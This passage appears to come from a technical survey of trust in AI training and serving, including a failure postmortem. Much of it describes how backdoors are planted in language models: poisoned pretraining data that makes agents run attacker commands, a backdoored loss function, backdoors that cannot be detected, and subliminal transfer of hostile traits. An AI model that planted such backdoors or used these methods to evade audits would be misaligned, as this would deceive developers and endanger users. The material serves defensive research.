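The pretraining result has narrower implications than readers might assume from the headline number. Gibberish output does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without post-training. Anthropic describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested was small by the standards of leading developers. The study didn't test whether the backdoors survive post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened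 a backdoor that made the model switch to German.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which developers filter. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion areas on other people's websites as a feasible route and presents a method for estimating how much of the text posted there survives collection and filtering.

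### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one produced the malicious command. The table shows the results for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

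| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as clean models on capability tests. A developer who ran only ordinary tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

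But 0.1% of the data in this experiment is about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and the trigger worked on only 0.8% of prompts in another run with 20 times as much poison, so much of the difference between such small figures is noise. The 2,500 documents thus had only a slight effect, even though Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many to produce gibberish. The file-path trigger might have worked more often, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it at the lower rates.

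The attack was stronger on larger models, which is worrying because leading models are far larger than those tested. However, the trend is based on three small models, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether it continues.

### A backdoor in the training code

An attacker can also leave the data alone and change the software. During training, a function called the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and the framework adjusts the weights to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put a backdoor into the code that computes this number, in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). The altered code works as follows:

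1. It takes the examples that the model is currently learning from and computes the ordinary loss.
2. It makes altered copies of them in memory, with the trigger added and the attacker's answers in place of the right ones, and computes a second loss on these copies.
3. It returns a weighted sum of the two, choosing the weights *α*₀ and *α*₁ so that the model learns both tasks:

total loss = *α*₀ × ordinary loss + *α*₁ × backdoor loss

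The rest of the training software then reduces the total as usual. The stored data contain no poisoned examples, and the model's architecture doesn't change. For example, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the loss code for one language model in Transformers, a widely used Hugging Face library. Their version passed all of the library's unit tests, the small automatic checks that developers run after each change.

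*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the victim's data, the code as it runs or the finished model. One change in a shared library or a compromised software package could therefore affect everyone who trains with it.

Like Thompson's compiler, which added a backdoor when it compiled the login program, this attack uses a corrupted tool to add a backdoor to honest input. It is easier to find than his, because the malicious lines stay in the training library's source, where a reviewer can read them. Nothing puts the lines back after someone deletes them, but models already trained with them keep their backdoors and have to be retrained.

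### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases inspectors cannot find a backdoor by searching the finished model alone. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

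Write *h* for an honestly trained classifier that answers +1 or −1, and *h̃* for the backdoored one. For an input *x*, the holder of the key can quickly compute an *x*′ close to *x* such that

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *h̃* from *h*. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There are three main constructions:

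| Construction applies to | The inspector may | It relies on the assumption that |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Query the model, but not look inside | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| Models trained with Random Fourier Features | Examine the weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer and random initial weights | Examine the weights and the training data | Finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, is hard |

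In the first construction, the attacker adds a check that reverses the model's answer if small details of the input form a valid digital signature. An inspector who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input where the original and altered models differ. Even someone who has seen several inputs altered to trigger the check can't make a new one. The backdoor can survive further training by the customer. The guarantee doesn't cover an inspector who examines the weights, since they might recognise the check.

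The other two constructions are more surprising because the attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The Random Fourier Features method draws many random patterns and learns how much weight to give each. The attacker draws the patterns from a distribution with a hidden regularity, which looks random to anyone without the key. Even if the attacker shows inspectors the random numbers, they can't find the regularity unless they can solve the underlying mathematical problem.

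The theorem also limits neural network verifiers. In a backdoored classifier, every input has a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. Suppose an honest training method always produced classifiers without such pairs, but an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for it. A fast, sound verifier that certified the honestly trained classifiers would have to reject the backdoored ones. It would therefore distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

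The two constructions that hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights apply to simple models, so they leave open whether a modern language model can carry a backdoor this hard to detect. Still, the theorem shows that inspecting a finished model can't be a general substitute for controlling its training.

An attacker who can supply only data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a rule that decides which inputs are triggers and reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could recover it by running the same procedure. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

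The argument is sound, but it assumes the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. In practice these are the hardest thing to get, and an attacker can make them very rare. Kaneko's result applies to reconstructing a known backdoor, so it doesn't help discover whether a model has one.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

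In the main experiment, researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction had no comparable effect.

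A harmful trait passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher, GPT-4.1, on insecure code, which made it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it produced. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave such answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of normal teachers. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave them about 8% of the time.

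The trait passed reliably from teacher to student only when the two had the same base model or a close match. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass it to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but other mismatched pairs couldn't. Putting the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them had no effect.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher changes its weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that translates small weight changes into changes in the outputs on some set of inputs. The teacher's outputs change by *Jd*. A student that takes one small step towards those outputs, reducing the squared error, moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between the two movements is

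*d* · (*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The argument needs the shared starting point because a different model would have a different *J*. It gives the direction of the movement but doesn't say whether the effect is large enough to notice.

In open models the effect is often fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same instructions, but only 12.9% when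 the test left them out, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. This is good evidence that the effect isn't inevitable. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies to the GPT results.

The hidden signal may also be fairly simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in small models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained when researchers replaced every number with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens.

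### Clean data that strengthens a poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that adding clean data can make matters worse. The researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that a normal teacher had written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

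Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so nothing in them links German to the name rather than the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the German instruction, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. The effect also occurs outside number lists and LoRA. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a small image classifier on 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

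An auditor who tested the 5,000 lists by training a model on them would therefore have declared them harmless. Checking each dataset separately isn't enough, because datasets that are harmless on their own can be harmful together, just as two harmless source files can make a harmful program.

### How far the comparison with Thompson's compiler goes

Subliminal learning looks much like Thompson's compiler, since reviewers can read everything that goes in and find nothing wrong.

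| | Thompson's compiler | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers read | Source code without the backdoor | Number lists that never mention the trait |
| What carries the behaviour | The installed compiler | Slight regularities in the lists |
| What it requires | The infected compiler must compile the source | The student must share the teacher's base model or a close match |
| How faithfully it passes on | As an exact copy | In part, depending on the training settings |
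| Who intends it | An attacker | Possibly nobody |

The most important difference is that Thompson's clean source contains no evidence of the hidden behaviour, while the training data does, because teachers with different traits write different lists of numbers. The evidence is there even if nobody knows how to interpret it. Somebody who had lists from a trusted copy of the teacher could compare how often each number appears.

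Ancestry matters in both cases, since Wheeler's test uses a second compiler with a different history, and a student with an unrelated base model usually doesn't pick up the teacher's trait. But Wheeler's test ends by comparing two files bit for bit, whereas two different base models trained on the same data end up with different weights even if nothing is wrong. The tester can therefore compare only the models' behaviour and has to guess which behaviour to look for.

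Thompson's compiler also recognised its own source code and reinserted the backdoor every time it compiled a new version of itself. The number lists contain no such mechanism. A trait would last through many generations of models only if each one happened to pass it on strongly enough.

### Repeating a training run

A more direct check, modelled on reproducible builds, would be to repeat the training. A developer could publish or deposit the data, code, settings and random numbers, and an auditor could retrain the model and compare the weights. A match would show that the weights came from those inputs. The check would expose undeclared data, and also a backdoored loss function if the auditor used clean training software. It wouldn't expose poisoned documents in the declared data, because the retrained model would learn the same backdoor.

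The random numbers need separate treatment because Goldwasser and colleagues hid two of their backdoors in them. They suggest that the auditor supply the numbers, that the developer prove the numbers were properly drawn, or that several parties, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

Training is difficult to repeat exactly because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so these small differences can grow. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even a correct repetition may therefore fail to match if the auditor uses different hardware or if the same hardware schedules its work differently. One remedy is to switch off the hardware features that cause the variation, but the auditor may not have the same hardware.

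*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes another method, in which the developer computes with extra digits and rounds the intermediate results. Rounding removes most small differences between cards. A difference survives only when a result lies almost exactly between two rounded values. If one card computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way each such result was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way.

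The method works across different graphics cards, but the extra digits slow training and the record takes up storage. The developer also has to trust the auditor with the weights. Future research would have to extend the scheme to distributed training, where many machines share the work, because developers train all the largest models that way. *Hawkeye* addresses the related problem of how an auditor can repeat a graphics card's calculations on an ordinary processor. These are useful steps, but they are still far from allowing anyone to independently repeat a leading model's training.

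Repeating the full run also takes about as much computation as the original. An auditor could avoid most of this by repeating only parts of the run. Suppose the developer saves the weights at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 segments, and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, using about 2% of the full computation. If the developer cheated in 100 segments, the auditor has about an 88% chance of catching it. If the developer cheated in only three, the chance falls to about 6%. Such brief cheating is a realistic worry, because Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred steps of a training run of about 142,000 steps to plant their German-switching backdoor.

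An auditor with a cryptographic proof that the training followed the prescribed procedure wouldn't have to repeat any of it. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also point out that the proof helps only if the customer has specified the procedure. A customer who hires a company for its expertise lets the company choose the procedure, and a proof that the company followed it doesn't show that the procedure was honest.

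## Failures recorded in data centres and AI services

Records from running systems show unintended failures, unlike most of the backdoors, leaks and bit flips described so far, which researchers created deliberately. The most useful records come from a few companies with very many machines, since someone with ten servers would probably never see a defect that affects one server in a thousand.

### Processor cores that give wrong answers

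A data-analysis system at Google began giving wrong answers after a change to a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made the servers use some rare instructions more often, and on a few machines those instructions malfunctioned. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) traced the errors to manufacturing defects that factory tests had missed.

Most software relies on the assumption that a core, one of the separate processing units on a chip, either works or stops. Some defective cores, however, have kept running and returned wrong values without reporting an error, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. A defect typically affects only one core on a chip and can appear long after installation. At Google, such cores caused a storage system to lose live data and made some database queries return different answers depending on which core handled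 them.

Google found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines, according to the extracts in DSHR's *Unreliability At Scale* (2021). Google withheld the exact rate for business reasons but said it had spent many decades of engineers' time on the problem.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a large library of tests that Meta, then called Facebook, ran on hundreds of thousands of machines. The tests exposed hundreds of faulty processors, very roughly one machine in a thousand, which is close to Google's rate although Meta counted differently. Earlier research had mostly studied random bit flips caused by radiation, and predicted far fewer errors. The defects Meta found were permanent and repeatable.

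One of them made files disappear. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. Part of the calculation raised 1.1 to a power and dropped the fraction. On core 59 of one processor, the results included

Int(1.1⁵²) = 142, which is correct

Int(1.1⁵³) = 0, which should be 156

so the program skipped some files that weren't empty, and they never reached the database. The machine's error logs were clean. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers started with 430,000 lines of machine-level code and cut them down to 60 that still reproduced the error.

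### How a checker on a faulty core approves a wrong answer

The most instructive of Google's cases involved AES, a standard encryption method. One core encrypted data wrongly, but its decryption contained a matching error. If *E* is correct encryption, and *E*′ and *D*′ are what the core actually computed, then for a message *m*

*D*′(*E*′(*m*)) = *m*, although *E*′(*m*) ≠ *E*(*m*)

Decrypting on the same core returned the original message, but decrypting on any other core produced gibberish. If a backup program on that core had checked each encrypted file by decrypting it and then deleted the original, every check would have succeeded, and the owner would have learned of the loss only when another core failed to decrypt the files.

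The same thing can happen to a proof kernel. Dixit and colleagues illustrate silent corruption with a processor that returns 5 for 2 × 3. If a program on such a core writes "2 × 3 = 5" into a proof, a kernel that recalculates the product on the same core will also get 5 and accept the proof. Rerunning the kernel won't help if the defect is repeatable, as it was on core 59. A proof that the kernel is correct won't help either, because it assumes that the processor follows its documented instruction set.

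An accidental error is more likely to make a kernel crash or reject a valid proof than to make it accept a false one, since few wrong values would make a false step look valid. Rechecking an important proof on a second machine removes most of the remaining risk, because two machines are very unlikely to have the same defect. This is one of the easiest ways to reduce a trusted base, and it catches accidental faults even if both machines run the same software.

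### Corruption in large training runs

Training a large model is unusually vulnerable to silent corruption. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and that a wrong value carries into every later step. Companies have reported the problem in several ways.

Google's first report on its Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), said that silent corruption could be expected to affect training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Of these, 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of the unexpected ones had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent corruption.

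For a later family of models, Google automatically repeated any training step whose measurements looked suspicious and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of a difference. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of the repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption. That comes to

0.25% × 6% = 0.015% of steps

or about one step in 6,700.

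*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. It classifies every unexpected interruption of a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Training run | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First Gemini models | Expected corruption events | One every week or two |
| Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 6 of 419 (1.4%) |
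| Gemini 2.5 | Steps confirmed as corrupt | About 0.015% |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors | 37 of 678 (5.5%) |

The two Meta figures don't show that corruption became more common, because the later category also includes errors in which a calculation produces something that isn't a number. Salpekar and colleagues also traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines, so a few faulty machines each stopped the job several times. If each machine held eight GPUs, as is common, the job used about 4,000 machines and roughly one in 570 was faulty. That is the same order of magnitude as the rates for ordinary processors in 2021.

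These faults were among the hardest to diagnose, and investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million. The engineers worked out which machine had handled that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

Meta then built a test that makes training repeatable on a single machine. It uses the same data each time and allows only operations that always give the same output for the same input, which means switching off some of the fastest routines. If many machines run this test and one ends up with different weights, that machine is faulty. The test is slower as a result, but it allows an exact comparison, much as reproducible builds let people compare two copies of a program bit for bit.

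### Training on faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a model when nobody notices a fault, which the records of interruptions don't show. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so any difference between the two models came from the hardware.

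Error rates varied widely between machines. In one test, the worst machine got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while three made no errors. Errors also came in bursts. One machine trained correctly for about 450 steps before its model began to diverge from the healthy copy.

When Ma and colleagues stopped to compare results after every part of a calculation, one machine made almost no mistakes in 4,000 steps, but it went wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the frequent pauses left the chips less busy, and that these defects appear mainly under heavy load. A test that runs on an idle machine may therefore pass hardware that fails in use.

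When models were trained from scratch, the loss followed the same curve on every faulty machine as on the healthy ones, even as the weights drifted apart. Fine-tuning on the faulty machines usually did no harm either, across six question-answering tasks. The final models' answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than they would have if the training data had been reordered. But one machine produced a model that scored 0% on a reading test, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine, because the loss had jumped near the end of training. The same machine trained normal models for mathematics and science questions.

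The experiment exaggerates the effect in that a single faulty machine did all the work, whereas in a large run it would be one among thousands. But the models were fairly small and the runs short, which may understate the effect. Still, it is good evidence that a normal loss curve doesn't mean the calculations were right. Random errors of this kind are very unlikely to plant a particular backdoor, but they could spoil an audit that repeats a training run and compares the weights, because an honest developer with one faulty machine would fail the comparison.

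*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD chips to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's. The rate of training failures on the AMD chips has more than halved from its peak, partly because engineers dealt with silent corruption. As evidence that the calculations are still correct, Meta reports that tens of models trained on both brands had losses within 0.3% of each other. This rules out gross errors but not all silent corruption, since Ma and colleagues saw corruption that didn't affect the loss at all.

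Ma and colleagues tried to detect silent corruption by adding checksums to matrix multiplications, the calculations that dominate training, but these didn't identify errors reliably. One reason, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, is that rounding the results to a 16-bit format can hide the discrepancy a checksum is meant to reveal. Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating calculations may be the best way to detect silent corruption reliably. They suggest a spare group of machines that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 1,000 groups, the spare group would check each one only once every 1,000 steps, so it could easily miss faults that come in short bursts.

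### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

The software that serves a trained model can fail even if every chip works. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate but overlapping faults in its serving software.

| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Effect |
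|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August to 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Engineers misconfigured Google-made chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| A compiler produced wrong code | Late August to at least 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

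The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. This figure can be much higher than the percentage of requests misrouted because each person sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of it happening at least once. The messages weren't independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. A minority of users therefore got many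 bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory.

Anthropic gives no comparable shares for the other two faults. Outsiders can't check the shares it does give, though a company has little reason to invent a figure as embarrassing as 16%.

### The compiler fault step by step

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software chooses one at random from the likeliest. The third fault was in this last step, on Google's TPU chips. It developed over nine months:

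1. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates. This happened when the software was set to choose the likeliest token every time. They added a workaround.
2. They later found the cause in the number formats. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, XLA, converted some of the operations to 32 bits because the chip handles that format faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token was likeliest.
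3. In late August 2025 they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. It was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the *k* likeliest tokens. For some batch sizes (numbers of requests handled together) and model settings, it returned completely wrong results.

A simplified example shows how the mismatch in the second step can remove a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4000, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation records 0.4004 as the highest probability, and another keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high, the second operation discards the most likely token.

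The approximate operation was fast because it allowed small errors among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. That tolerance also made the bug harder to catch, because a tester first had to decide how much error was too much. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the approximate one, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

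Anthropic replaced the operation with an exact version, which was only slightly slower, and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits. The case resembles the attack by Chen and colleagues, in which a compiler's tiny rounding changes activated a planted backdoor. Nobody had planted anything in Anthropic's model, but a compiler's choice of number format still changed its output while its weights were intact.

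### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic tested its models with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released changes to small groups first. It says these methods missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong word in the middle of an answer may irritate a reader without changing the final result, which is what most benchmarks score.

The faults were also hard to detect with benchmarks. If a healthy model answers 80% of a 500-question benchmark correctly, chance alone typically moves its score by nearly two percentage points between runs. A fault that ruins 0.8% of answers lowers the score by less than one point, so a single run can't reveal it. A fault that ruins 16% would be obvious only if someone ran the benchmark on the affected servers during the affected hours. Anthropic has since promised to test its live systems continuously and has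 developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, since engineers couldn't freely read conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change. User complaints alerted the company to the failure, which its own checks had missed.

These faults lasted weeks in a service with millions of users, so they show that an evaluation of a model applies only to the software and hardware that served it at the time. We can't tell from them how common such faults are. Anthropic says it doesn't usually publish this much detail about its infrastructure.

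### Why identical requests get different answers

Such faults are hard to notice partly because a healthy service also gives varying answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software chooses tokens at random, but answers can still vary when this randomness is switched off.

In September 2025 researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a language model can answer the same request differently mainly because servers group requests into batches, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed graphics cards, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time, changing the rounding. As Willison (2025) reports, the researchers found that a language model usually doesn't need the type of addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. But the software splits its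 sums differently for different batch sizes, which also changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. One of the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built exploited a similar effect.

The proposed fix is batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without the fix and one with it. Morph, which offers AI models for editing code, estimates the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

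Repeatable answers may be worth their drawbacks for more than convenience. If a service always gives the same answer to the same request, an engineer can send that request to every server and treat any difference as a fault, as Meta's repeatable training test does for hardware. This would probably have made the wrong results from the approximate top-k operation easier to spot, because the engineers wouldn't have needed to separate them from ordinary variation. The method doesn't detect a mistake that every server makes, since all the answers would agree.

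Deterministic inference also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just generated. If the software that generates the answers rounds differently from the software that updates the weights, the model in effect learns from a slightly different model's answers. Thinking Machines found in experiments that this mismatch could make training unstable, and that deterministic inference removed the problem.

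### A flaw copied between inference engines

Inference engines, the programs that run large models, can also let an intruder in. A large model needs several processes, often on several machines, which send each other messages. Many engines are written in Python and used its standard pickle tool to turn objects into bytes for sending and back on arrival. Pickle is convenient but dangerous with untrusted data, because the bytes can contain instructions that the receiving program carries out while it rebuilds the object.

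Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that several engines used pickle to decode messages received through the ZeroMQ messaging library. An attacker who could reach the connection could run any program on the server by sending a prepared message. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's software for its Llama models, which has published severity scores of 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*, the flaw affected six projects: Meta's Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max.

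The flaw spread because programmers copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. An attacker could therefore have broken into two engines with different owners using much the same message. Running a model on both engines and comparing the answers is also a less reliable way to catch errors, since both may contain the same mistake. Lean4lean had a similar weakness when used as a second proof checker.

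Oligo found the openings by reading code, which doesn't show how often anyone used them. An intruder on such a server could in principle change the model's weights, its answers or the logs that a monitor reads. Operators usually protect these connections by keeping them on an internal network that outsiders can't reach. That isolation has to be tested too, because in 2026 AI developers disclosed that some test environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

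### Estimating the failures nobody noticed

Every count so far includes only detected failures. In principle, a company can measure how much its detectors miss by causing failures on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues did this with a tool that finds the server responsible when a training job hangs. They injected about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

This works less well for silent corruption because artificial faults differ from real ones, a criticism Ma and colleagues make of most earlier research. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* adds that when a bit flips in the middle of a long sum, the numbers added afterwards may largely mask the error, so real faults often change a result much less than the size of the flipped bit suggests. The paper cites experiments in which permanent GPU faults distorted a model's parameters without any sign in the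 loss, and concludes that the most damaging corruption is "the kind that is never counted". That is hard to prove, but Google's figure of one corrupt step in 6,700 is a lower limit, because Google repeated only the steps that already looked suspicious.

The published numbers also come from a handful of companies, mainly Google and Meta, which have invested heavily in detection. A low count from another company could mean that its hardware is good or that its tests are poor, and most companies publish no count at all. Their silence isn't reassuring. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, as in the 2021 records, and faults occur independently, the chance that a company with 4,000 machines has none is

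0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

so a company of that size that has never found silent corruption has most likely missed it.

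## Rebuilding compilers, checkers and processors with proofs

A few researchers have rebuilt whole layers with machine-checked proofs so that nobody has to take them on trust, whereas companies usually repair a faulty layer or test it more often. Rebuilding works best when the proofs of neighbouring layers connect, because everything between the top and the bottom then drops out of the trusted base. *Verified Software Toolchain* (Appel, 2011) describes a plan for a chain of connected proofs for C programs. Apart from the proof assistant, users would have to trust only the definition of what each machine instruction does. Some of the chain's links did not exist yet when Appel wrote. The CakeML project has since built its own chain, which extends down to a processor's design.

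### A compiler that compiles itself inside the logic

CakeML is a programming language based on a large part of Standard ML. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) traces the project to about 2012, when Myreen and Scott Owens objected to the common practice of proving a program correct in a proof assistant and then exporting it as ordinary source code, with no proof that the exported code did the same thing.

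The theorem about CakeML's compiler mainly assumes that the source program never hits a run-time error, the machine code is in the right place in memory, and calls to the operating system behave as modelled. Under these conditions, the machine code does only what the source program may do, except that it may run out of memory and stop partway. This exception is necessary because CakeML sets no limit on the size of numbers and lists, but real machines have finite memory. Myreen calls it an "irritating get-out clause". Later work lets programmers prove that a particular program stays within a fixed amount of memory.

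Developers still have to turn a verified compiler into machine code. CompCert's developers export theirs to OCaml and compile it with an ordinary compiler, so a backdoor like Thompson's could enter at that point. CakeML's developers stay inside the proof assistant HOL4:

1. They define the compiler as a mathematical function, compile, and prove the theorem above about it.
2. A tool turns this function into a CakeML program *s* and proves that *s* computes the same function.
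3. HOL4 works out compile(*s*) by applying the definitions step by step. This gives a theorem of the form compile(*s*) = *b*, where *b* is a list of bytes.
4. The developers apply the compiler's own theorem to this equation. It follows that the bytes *b*, when they run, compute compile.

No existing compiler translates *s*, so none can add a backdoor to *b* as Thompson's did. But HOL4 is an ML program built with the Poly/ML compiler, and a malicious Poly/ML could make HOL4 accept a false equation for *b* or change the bytes as HOL4 writes them to a file. This would be much harder than recognising a few lines of login source, though not impossible.

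Kumar, Mullen and colleagues (2018), in *Software Verification with ITPs Should Use Binary Code Extraction*, list what the users of a verified CakeML program must still trust:

- HOL4, which includes about 4,000 lines in its kernel, Poly/ML, and the operating system and hardware on which HOL4 runs.
- The specification.
- The short function that writes the proved bytes to a file, and the tools that link and load that file.
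- The model of the processor, and the assumption that other programs stay out of CakeML's memory.
- A small interface to the operating system, written in C, and the C compiler that translates it.

Kanabar (2023) made the processor model easier to trust by proving a version of CakeML's compiler theorem against the official specification of Armv8, a family of Arm processors. Users no longer depend on a model that CakeML's developers wrote by hand, but they still have to trust that the chip follows the specification.

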